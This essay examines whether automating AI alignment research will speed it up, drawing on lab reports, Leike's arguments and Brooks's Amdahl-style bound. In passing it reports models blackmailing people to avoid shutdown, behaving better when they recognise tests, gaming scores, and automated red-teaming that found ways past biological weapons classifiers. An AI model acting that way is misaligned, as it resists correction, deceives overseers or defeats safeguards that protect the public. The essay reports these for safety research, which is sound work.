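# Will automating alignment research deliver the speedups its proponents expect?

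## What alignment research involves and how a speedup is measured

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking whether they do. Several companies that build the most capable systems plan to give AI a growing share of this work, and they expect it to go much faster as a result. The size of any speedup depends on which parts of the work AI can take over and how long the remaining parts take.

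The companies are in a hurry because they also use AI to speed up capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it was building an automated researcher partly to help with alignment, and that it could not assume progress in alignment and safety would keep pace. In August 2026, Anthropic said the purpose of automating alignment research was "to let safety research keep pace". Google DeepMind also has a team for automated alignment research, according to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on an open letter about the automation of AI development. Its signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, saw a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

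Few people do alignment research. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (Transformer, 2026) estimated that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and roughly six times that by 2025. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if AI labour advances capabilities while safety work depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

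Whether alignment research keeps pace, though, also depends on how much automation speeds up capabilities research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, pointed out that an AI system needs very nearly the same abilities to run alignment experiments as to run capabilities experiments. If the same tools make both kinds of research three times faster, alignment research does not speed up relative to capabilities research.

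### What alignment researchers do

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do rather than how well it does it. Transformer's explanation for general readers notes that an aligned system might be too stupid to succeed at what its user wants, and that a system aligned with a scammer might run an excellent phishing campaign. Other definitions require more, such as Fortune's (2026) description of alignment as ensuring that models follow human intentions and also adhere to human values. In practice, researchers mostly break the problem into particular failures, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

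Some alignment research tries to fix a model's behaviour through further training. A researcher who wants a model to deceive less prepares examples of honest behaviour, trains the model on them, and measures how often it still deceives. One published method reduces sycophancy by training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researcher must also check for side effects, since safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests or do worse at ordinary tasks.

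Other researchers build evaluations to detect misbehaviour. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, described in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) how the company does this with automated auditing. The researchers give one AI system, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as one in which the model under test will soon be shut down unless it harms someone. The auditor converses with that model and tries to elicit bad behaviour, and a separate AI system then judges the transcript. Leike called this the best available measure of alignment, but a very imperfect one. One problem is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

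Another line of work, called scalable oversight, prepares for models that are more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers cannot study such models in advance, so they use a stand-in, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which a small, weak model takes the human's role and teaches a stronger one. At worst, the stronger model ends up only as good as its teacher, while at best it makes sense of the teacher's flawed guidance and performs as well as it can. Researchers look for training methods that bring the stronger model closer to that best case.

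All of this is empirical work, done by running experiments and observing the results. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes it from conceptual alignment research, the theoretical work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and from direct alignment work, the engineering of making a particular system as aligned as possible. These categories overlap. For example, he counts designing tests and metrics as conceptual work, but in current practice the people who run experiments do it, and they often find it the hardest part.

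### The stages of a project

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model will deceive users less if she trains it on examples in which it admits its own mistakes. Her project would go roughly like this:

1. **Choose a question.** She picks this idea over dozens of others, on the strength of earlier results or a hunch. Judgement about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing goes by the name of research taste.
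2. **Design a test.** She settles what will count as deception, how to measure it, which untreated model to compare against, and what outcome would show that she was wrong.
3. **Write the code.** She assembles the training examples and writes the programs that train the model, question it and record its answers.
4. **Run the experiments.** Computers train and test each version, for hours or days, while she watches for crashes.
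5. **Read the results.** She goes through the scores and a good many of the transcripts behind them.
6. **Decide what they show.** A lower deception score may mean a more honest model. It may also mean a model that has learned to spot the test, or one that now dodges the questions.
7. **Have others check it.** Colleagues look for errors in the code and the reasoning, and other groups try the method on other models.

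Researchers seldom go through the stages in order. After a puzzling result at stage 5, they return to stage 2 or 3, and when an idea fails, as most do, they start over. How long a project takes therefore depends on the number of rounds and the length of each.

Organisations divide the same work differently. The research group Epoch AI (2026) created a taxonomy of AI research tasks because the standard catalogue of occupations, O*NET, described them too vaguely to track automation. OpenAI uses the taxonomy's six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses two categories, engineering and research. Engineering covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training runs, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. By that division, stages 3 and 4 are mostly engineering,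 and the rest is mostly research.

The length of stage 4 depends on the computers, so a faster programmer does not shorten it. Researchers can shorten it by experimenting on small models. Wen and colleagues chose their models partly to keep each training run under two hours. But at stage 6, someone then has to judge whether a finding about a small model holds for a large one.

Stages 2 and 6 are also where alignment research differs most from capabilities research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why. A capabilities researcher can usually measure what she wants to improve by training the model, running the benchmark and seeing whether the score went up. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do something harmful in a real situation, but she cannot safely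 give it the chance. She has to study proxies, such as staged scenarios, weaker models or signals from inside the network, and argue from them to the real case. Writing the code is a crisp task, meaning that anyone can clearly check whether it succeeded, while arguing from proxies is a fuzzy task, on which experts may disagree.

### From assistant to handover

People use "automating research" for several quite different arrangements.

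In the most modest form of automation, a person runs the project and uses AI as an assistant for pieces of it. *When AI builds itself* recounts that Anthropic's staff began by copying short snippets of code from a chatbot and later used systems that write and edit whole files. However much the assistant writes, the researcher still decides what to ask it for and what to do with the answer.

An agent can instead take on a project and complete it. Wen and colleagues gave a research problem to a team of agents, each of which they call an automated alignment researcher (AAR). The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared findings and code with one another. People still chose the problem and the way to score solutions, so the agents took over stages 3 to 5 in the list above and a good part of stages 2 and 6. OpenAI's "research intern" does somewhat less. It carries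 out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had such a system and aimed to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, a full automated researcher could set its own research questions.

In a handover, AI sets the direction as well. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine reaches this point gradually. Developers first build agents that can do empirical work and confirm that these agents are not secretly working against them. They then use the agents to study the safety of each new generation, automating more of the research each time. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, the developers give them the main responsibility. Agents would by then invent new lines of research and new ways to measure progress, while human researchers would resemble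 a funding body that reads reports and allocates money. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more strictly, for the point at which humans no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

Each of these arrangements limits the speed of research in a different way. A researcher with an assistant is still limited by her own working hours. If agents complete whole projects, she needs time only to set problems and judge answers, but there may be a great many answers to judge. After a full handover, progress would be limited by computing power. Carlsmith describes a possibility in between, in which the agents carry on without waiting for approval while people read the work as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. Human review then delays the project little, provided that the reviewers can keep up and can recognise problems.

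### Four measures of speed

Claims about how much AI speeds up research often sound contradictory because they concern different quantities.

The simplest measure is task speedup, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If writing a program takes four hours without AI and one hour with it, the task speedup is four. The figure applies only to that task, and people tend to use AI where it helps them most. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, therefore cautioned in February against treating the time people save on AI-assisted tasks as a gain in their productivity. Someone who finishes such tasks ten times faster probably does not create ten times as much value.

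Value uplift is the factor by which AI raises the value of what a person produces in a given time. Researcher uplift is the corresponding measure for a researcher's whole job, including the parts that AI does not touch.

Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week, twenty of them on coding and twenty on reading, planning, meetings and interpreting results. An assistant makes her coding four times faster and changes nothing else. Her coding now takes five hours and the other work still takes twenty, so she does what used to be a week's work in twenty-five hours, which makes her 1.6 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, she would only be twice as fast.

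The answer depends partly on how she uses the remaining fifteen hours of her week. Suppose she still codes for twenty hours a week and writes four times as much code as before. Without AI, her new week's output would have taken a hundred hours, so by that measure she is 2.5 times as productive. But she never needed four times as much code, and some of the extra is worth little. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from his workplace, including a tool nobody would have built by hand that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

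In a note published in May, METR (2026) showed that value uplift should normally lie between the two figures, here 1.6 and 2.5. The figure based on the old mix of tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time towards work that AI has made faster. Using the new mix gives a figure that is too high, because it counts the full time that some tasks would have taken without AI, even though they were never worth that much time. The result assumes that people know how much AI helps them and divide their time sensibly, and METR warns that in practice they may do neither.

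Overall research speedup is the factor by which a whole field or laboratory advances faster, given its limits of labour, computing power and time. It can be much smaller than researcher uplift. If every member of a team becomes twice as productive but the team has no more computers than before, experiments have to wait for computing time. Kwa thinks this is probably why his estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic was higher than the company's own estimate of its overall research speedup. Anthropic also found that human review of code became a bottleneck once its staff were producing much more of it.

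For alignment research, overall speedup is the figure that matters and also the hardest to measure. Researcher uplift describes a person working with tools, so it no longer applies once agents do the research on their own. Overall speedup still applies then, but measuring it requires a way to tell how far the field has advanced. Capabilities researchers can time how long it takes to reach a given benchmark score. For alignment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) concedes that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds progress towards aligned AI, and it studies failures that already have public benchmarks.

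### Three positions

Leike expects a large speedup even if AI never learns the parts of research that call for taste, because those parts take up only a small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. A more sceptical view is that the essential complexity of alignment, the difficulty that belongs to the problem itself, limits any speedup. This view draws on the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued in 1986 that better tools remove only the accidental complexity of software, the difficulty that comes from the tools and methods. Others think the limit is checking, because agents may produce findings faster than anyone can tell which are sound. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research the errors that go undetected will often be the ones human reviewers are worst at catching.

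## The case for a large speedup

Leike first made the case for automating alignment research in 2022, when he worked at OpenAI. He thought people might be unable to solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, and didn't need to. They could build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up the research, then use it to align more capable successors. He called this system a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. It would ease the shortage of researchers, because a company could make progress by buying computing power.

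Carlsmith, who adopted the term, counts a system as an alignment MVP if it can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could therefore build the MVP first and then have its help. Carlsmith thinks this route is probably also faster, because he expects the MVP to be much easier to build and the research after it to be quick and easy to scale up.

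### Superalignment

OpenAI took up the plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at very large scale. To test whether they could trust it, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods detected them.

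Leike explained the timetable to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an AI safety podcast episode. After two years the team should know which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, and after three the researcher should be mostly finished. That left about a year to work out how to align superintelligence. Leike said he did not know what a solution would look like and doubted that anyone did. He had also found that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not smart enough to help much with the research, so the plan depended on better models arriving in time. He thought that if they came late, the problem would also be less urgent.

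The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. According to one of these people, OpenAI never made clear whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

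OpenAI ended the programme before any model could do the job, so its failure is weak evidence about whether an automated researcher would speed up alignment. It is stronger evidence about whether alignment research would get enough computing power. Running many automated researchers takes chips that a company could also use for its products and capabilities research, and by these accounts OpenAI was unwilling to give enough chips to even a small team of people.

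### Leike's argument in 2026

Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, he thought an automated alignment researcher was in sight. Anthropic's Claude models already wrote almost all of his colleagues' research code, read most of the transcripts, and could run standard experiments mostly by themselves. They could also pass the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep such tools. Leike expected to get the rest of the way through many small improvements to existing models.

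His case for a large speedup comes down to five premises.

The automated researcher only has to be as good at alignment research as people are. Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but he would leave that to the automated researchers. He argues that if people could work out how to do it, a system with the same ability could too. People would also have to trust the system, and Leike was encouraged by results from 2025. Anthropic's newer models did much better in automated audits than those released a few months earlier, and fairly simple extra training almost eliminated one type of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike's argument depends on human-level researchers being able to solve the problem. Carlsmith considers the possibility that no amount of human-level research would be enough. Even then, automation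 might produce evidence of the danger, and so a reason not to build superintelligence.

Leike also thinks people can tell whether the research is good, because a human-level system would produce work they can read, in the field they know best. In 2023 he argued more generally that judging research is easier than doing it, as recognising a good idea in a paper is far easier than coming up with it. When Filan pointed out that alignment researchers disagree about what good alignment research is, Leike replied that the problem was hard and the field still immature. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can check such work reliably.

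In several areas of alignment, researchers can score their progress, so agents can try ideas and keep whatever raises the score without waiting for a person to judge each attempt. One score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which researchers use when a weak model teaches a stronger one. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the teacher's flawed answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap, for a PGR of 0.75. Leike also mentions automated audits, which score the models a company is about to release, and automated attacks, which score methods for containing an AI system that might try to do harm. Where no score exists, he would write a detailed marking scheme and refine it until agents could no longer easily game it.

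This has already worked on some problems. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had found fixes for all ten alignment failures it gave them. But somebody has to create the scores, and Wen and colleagues, including Leike, expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

Leike says that judgement takes up little of a researcher's time, but he gives no figure, and the maximum speedup depends on it. If judgement takes 5% of the time and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most twenty times faster. If it takes 20%, the limit is five times.

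Finally, many copies of an automated researcher can work at once. Leike told Filan that recruiting AI is much faster than recruiting people, since "all you need to do is buy more GPUs" (the chips that AI systems run on). Wen and colleagues used agents that cost about $22 an hour each. A company could run thousands of them for a week and then switch them off, which it cannot do with staff.

### If research taste resists automation

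Leike accepts that AI may not acquire good research taste, because nobody knows how to evaluate taste reliably. He suggests that researchers could train models on examples chosen to teach taste. They could let models try many ideas, including ones that a person with better taste would have dismissed, and then pick out the interesting findings. They could also have models repeat the most interesting experiments many times to check that the results hold. The last two approaches use computing power to make up for poor judgement, so they suit areas where experiments need little compute and a good result is easy to recognise. Even if none of this works, Leike expects researchers to get far more done once AI does all the engineering.

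That is a change of emphasis from 2023, when Leike divided alignment research into ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and running experiments, and everything else, including choosing which experiments to run. He expected the wider field to automate the ordinary work. His team's job was to automate the rest, which he thought would have a very large effect because alignment was still confusing and experts disagreed about what to do next. Filan objected that working out what is needed for an aligned AI might be a significant part of the difficulty. Leike answered that people could break the work into small tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, and then combine the results.

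Both views can be right. The share of time that judgement takes limits how much research a team can produce, but it does not measure how useful that research will be. A team that runs ten times as many experiments on the wrong question does not make ten times as much progress, and a decision that takes an afternoon may determine whether the next three months of experiments are useful.

Leike says his own team spent a good part of 2025 trying to get models to do better on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve. He acknowledges that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, and he relies on the areas with scores to get around the difficulty. He also expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people no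 longer understand what models are doing. Researchers would then be trying to raise a score on a test they could neither look at nor fully trust. Leike considers this the hard part of alignment and leaves it to the automated researchers, who would have to use what they learn on scored problems to solve an unscored one.

### How large a speedup

Proponents have put few numbers on the speedup. In 2023 Leike told Filan that he would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the team would then produce 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research. If people do only 1% of the work behind each result, they can produce up to 100 times as many results, and if they do 0.1%, up to 1,000 times as many. Those gains would also require computing power to grow with the number of experiments, and none of the remaining human work could be slow. Leike did not say when such near-complete automation would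 happen.

Leike also spoke of automated researchers that do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even one thousand years of work in a week would take about 52,000 people working at normal speed. Transformer's estimate for 2025 implies that only about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI. This was not a forecast either. He thought AI was reasonably likely to start improving very quickly, and automated researchers were his idea of how alignment research might keep up.

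Wen and colleagues say that running thousands of agents in parallel could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours. In their own experiment, nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours or so over five days. Doing the same work in one hour would require about 800 agents that never had to wait for one another's results. The experiments would also have to be shorter, since one training run could last nearly two hours.

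Anthropic has measured a speedup of this kind on one task. It had been running contests that paid outsiders to find ways past its biological weapons classifiers, which are filters that stop its models from helping people make such weapons. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and that it took 24 to 48 hours, while the contests had taken weeks to months. The contest times are calendar time, so they don't show how many hours the entrants worked. Finding a way past a filter is also a well-defined task, which makes it one of the easiest kinds of safety work to automate.

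OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, whether or not the task succeeds, so this ratio does not measure a speedup. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output. OpenAI expects research to speed up less than its measures of agent use suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and computing power may become scarcer.

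None of these numbers is a forecast of the overall speedup in alignment research. Leike's 2026 essay does not give a forecast either, although he clearly expects the speedup to be large.

### Why proponents want speed

Carlsmith fears that human safety researchers will run out of time, and he bases this fear on two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI does more of the work of building its successor, which can then do even more of that work. In the second, AI improves people's ability to handle more capable AI. Companies could hold back the first loop to give the second more time, but Carlsmith doubts they would do so for long. He therefore wants alignment research to be able to move at machine speed too.

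He would start with empirical research, because experiments show whether an idea works. The automated researchers could then test and improve the methods people need for judging conceptual research, which they mostly have to evaluate by thinking it through. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rush through a great deal of automated alignment research while capabilities are exploding, and he also wants the companies to slow down.

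Leike argued in 2023 that automation would help alignment more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on alignment. Whether he is right depends on how companies divide the agents. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and each group gets 1,000 agents that are each as productive as one person. The alignment workforce grows elevenfold, while the capabilities workforce doubles. If each group instead gets agents in proportion to its size, both workforces grow by the same factor and alignment gets no relative advantage. The first outcome requires a company to give alignment far more computing power per person than capabilities, and what happened to the Superalignment team gives reason to doubt that companies will do this.

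In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's current chief scientist also combined a push for automation with a call to slow down (Pachocki, 2026). He listed building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among the company's top priorities. He wrote that OpenAI was even holding back work on making its models better at mathematics research because automated alignment research was more urgent. But he warned that alignment may not advance fast enough relative to general capability, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

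Slowing down may gain less time than it appears to. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models, the Astra class, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments with those models fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models.

### The targets, and how past forecasts have done

OpenAI set its current targets in autumn 2025. The Information reported at the time that Pachocki predicted AI systems would do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

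OpenAI met the first target on time, though by its own modest definition of an intern. It gave no pass mark, and its figures show that the agents still needed substantial human direction. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' work. In Leike's terms, the agents have taken over much of the engineering but little of the judgement.

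OpenAI says only that it is making "strong progress" toward its March 2028 target. That target is for AI research in general, though the company notes that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. Some people at Anthropic expect a similar pace. According to Lermen (2026), co-founder Jack Clark said in May that there was a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are about when AI will be able to do the work, and neither includes an estimate of how much faster alignment would then advance.

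The recent record does not support dismissing forecasts like these as hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

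Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, which he does not claim, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about AI's capabilities or revenue. Forecasts about its wider effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. A forecast that alignment research will go much faster depends on both capabilities and wider effects, since AI must be able to do the work and the work must then lead to progress in the field.

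## The case for a ceiling, from Brooks's "No Silver Bullet"

Leike expects a large speedup even if AI takes over only the engineering side of alignment research. People once had similar hopes for new programming tools, and Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that they would be disappointed. Managers wanted a silver bullet that would make software costs fall as fast as the cost of hardware, which had improved about a millionfold in performance per dollar over the previous 30 years.

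Brooks's prediction was fairly narrow. Looking ten years ahead, he saw no single development, in technology or management, that by itself promised "even one order of magnitude improvement in productivity, in reliability, in simplicity". He still expected programmers to get faster, and thought a disciplined effort to develop many innovations together should bring the tenfold gain that none of them would bring alone.

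### Essence and accident

Following Aristotle, Brooks distinguished essential complexity, which belongs to the problem, from accidental complexity, which comes from the tools and methods. "Accidental" here means incidental rather than due to chance.

To build a payroll program, somebody has to work out how overtime, tax and sick pay interact, and what happens when an employee changes jobs mid-month. These interlocking concepts are the essence of the program, and they stay the same whatever language the programmer uses. Writing them in code and making it run fast enough on the available machine are accidental tasks. Brooks believed the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing the concepts. Programmers still made syntax errors, but he thought these were trivial compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

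Brooks named four properties that make the essence of software hard. One is complexity. No two parts of a program are alike, because programmers merge any that are, so a bigger program has more distinct parts rather than more copies of the same ones. The parts also interact, and a program's complexity grows much faster than its size. Another property is conformity. Software has to fit rules and interfaces that different people designed at different times, often for no deep reason, and redesigning the software cannot simplify them.

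The third difficulty is changeability. People find new uses for a successful program, and it outlives the machine it was written for, so somebody always has to modify it. The last is invisibility. An architect can spot a contradiction in a floor plan, but software has no natural shape in space. A diagram can show the flow of control or the flow of data, but overlaying several such diagrams seldom gives a clear view of the whole.

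### How the bound works

Brooks wrote the time a task takes as a sum over its components:

time of task = Σ (frequency)ᵢ × (time)ᵢ

This multiplies how often each component occurs by how long it takes each time. Suppose a program requires 20 design decisions of four hours each and 160 rounds of compiling and fixing at half an hour each. That makes 80 hours of design and 80 hours of compiling and fixing. If a tool made the compiling and fixing instantaneous, the 80 hours of design would remain, so the project would go twice as fast, and no further improvement to the tool could speed it up more.

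The general formula follows in two steps. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a tool make a share p of it k times faster. That share now takes p/k, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/k, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work that gets faster (p) | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
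|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If half the work gets faster, the gain stays below 2 however large k is. For a tenfold gain, the new total must be a tenth of the old one, so the untouched part must be less than a tenth and p must be above 0.9. If k is 100, p must be about 0.91. Brooks likewise argued that unless accidental work is more than nine tenths of all effort, shrinking it to nothing will not bring a tenfold gain.

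Brooks also thought that conceptual work already took most of a programmer's time. If less than half the work is accidental, then all future tools that reduce only the accidental part will together fail to double productivity, however long they take to develop. That is a much stronger claim than his headline prediction.

Engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about computers with many processors. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), p is the share of a computation that can run in parallel, and k is the number of processors. Brooks did not mention Amdahl. Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, recognised Amdahl's reasoning in Brooks's argument but rejected Brooks's conclusion. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents, and assumes that the part that stays slow is whatever is new in a task and so needs human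 thought. Its simulations check that the conclusions follow from that assumption, but don't test whether the assumption is true.

The formula also assumes a fixed split between the two kinds of work. In practice, people do more of whatever has become easier, which METR's analysis of value uplift allows for. *The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly uses Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's, to argue that agents may let people handle more routine problems in the same time, even if people don't solve a given new problem much sooner.

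Economists have a more general version of this limit, in which plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, raising the ceiling without removing it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research this way. A number between 0 and 1, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. At 0, no substitution is possible and the limit is the same as Amdahl's. At 0.5, in a standard model of this kind, the maximum speedup when AI does half the tasks instantly is 4 instead of 2.

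The paper also distinguishes two ways AI can improve. It can become more efficient at tasks it already does (a larger k) or become able to do more tasks (a larger p). A larger k brings research closer to its ceiling, but only a larger p raises the ceiling. The model assumes AI never becomes able to do every research task, and without that assumption the ceiling could eventually disappear.

### What Brooks expected from AI

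Brooks disagreed with the many people who expected AI to transform programming. He wrote that the hard thing about building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

Brooks gave most attention to expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules collected from human experts. He imagined one that advised programmers on testing. At first it would suggest possible causes of a fault, much like a pilot's checklist, and its suggestions would become more specific as people added rules about the program. The main obstacle was getting the rules, which required experts who knew why they did things and an efficient way to extract their knowledge. He thought the greatest benefit would be giving inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. He called this "no small contribution" because the gap between the best practice and the average was very wide.

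Brooks was more doubtful about automatic programming, in which a computer generates a program from a statement of the problem. The computer scientist David Parnas had argued that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people then had. Parnas said that in most cases a person still had to specify the method of solution. Brooks allowed some exceptions, such as programs for sorting and for solving certain differential equations. These problems can be described by a few parameters, and they have many methods of solution and clear rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software.

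Automatic programming has since gone further than Brooks expected. The programmer Wes McKinney, in an article on Brooks and coding agents, reports that he basically no longer writes code, and that agents write large amounts for him in a language he has never written by hand. Brooks's bound still holds, because it already allows for a tool that reduces the accidental work to zero. A tool that also did the conceptual work would break the bound, but Brooks had no reason to expect one from the AI of his day.

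Brooks had a similar reservation about program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program is correct. Even a perfect proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and he thought the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

### Attacks on the essence

Brooks thought people could make progress on essential difficulties, and he recommended four ways of doing it.

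Brooks's most radical proposal was to buy software instead of building it. If n customers use one program, its developers are in effect n times as productive. He also recommended building rapid prototypes that perform a system's main functions but ignore the exceptions. Clients do not know exactly what they want, he argued, and cannot find out until they have tried some versions. For the same reason, he wanted teams to grow software gradually. They would start with a skeleton that runs but does nothing useful, then add one function at a time, so that they always had a working system. He also wanted companies to find and train great designers as carefully as they did managers, because studies had found that the differences between great and average designers approached a factor of ten.

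These proposals explain how Brooks could expect a tenfold gain from many innovations together while denying that any one tool would bring it. The ceiling applies to tools that don't help with the conceptual work. A method that helps people decide what to build, or removes the need to decide, can exceed it.

### The claim in 1995

Brooks returned to the argument in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, a chapter he added to the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*. Nine years into the decade his prediction covered, he said his position had not changed. If anything, he thought he had been too optimistic in expecting a tenfold gain from all the innovations together.

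Brooks now said that the argument depended on how much of the total effort goes into forming the concepts and how much into representing them accurately. He guessed that representing them took about half or less, and called this "my opinion, and that is all". Measurement could in principle settle the question, though the two kinds of work are not always easy to separate. Fixing bugs, for example, involves both, since overlooking an exception to a rule is a conceptual error, while mishandling the computer's memory is an error of representation. Brooks noted that nobody had told him, in public or in private, that representation, the accidental part, took as much as nine tenths of the effort.

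The computer scientist David Harel suggested that if Brooks had published the same essay in 1952, the progress of the following decades would have refuted it. Brooks replied that nobody could have written it in 1952, because accidental difficulties plainly dominated programming then. His answer is reasonable, but it means a ceiling holds only for a particular mix of work at a particular time. Suppose accidental tasks take 90% of a job and a tool makes them ten times faster. The job then takes 19% of its former time, and accidental tasks make up only 47% of what remains. Another tool for accidental tasks could make the job at most 1.9 times faster.

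### From software to alignment research

Applied to alignment research, the argument goes like this:

1. The time a project takes is the time spent expressing and running ideas plus the time spent deciding what to test and what the results mean.
2. AI makes expressing and running ideas much faster.
3. Deciding stays about as slow as before, and extra experiments cannot make up for it.
4. Deciding takes a substantial share of the time.

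If p is the share that goes into expressing and running ideas, AI cannot speed up the research by more than 1/(1 − p).

The arithmetic and the division of work into concepts and their expression come from Brooks. He also believed that the concepts took most of the time, but he was writing about building software. The claim that deciding takes up much of alignment research was added to his argument, as were both claims about what AI does.

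The claim that AI speeds up the expression of ideas is the safest of these additions. Leike reports that Claude models write almost all of his colleagues' research code. In McKinney's experience, accidental complexity is "no problem at all anymore", although agents also create some of their own by adding unnecessary code. Once his projects approached 100,000 lines, the agents began to struggle with the bloat.

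Brooks also counted a lack of machine time as an accidental difficulty, but faster coding doesn't relieve it. If a project spends 50% of its time on deciding, 30% on coding and 20% on waiting for computers, removing all the accidental work (the coding and the waiting) would make it twice as fast, but removing only the coding would make it about 1.4 times as fast. For alignment research, p therefore has to be the share of the work that AI speeds up, which may be smaller than the accidental share.

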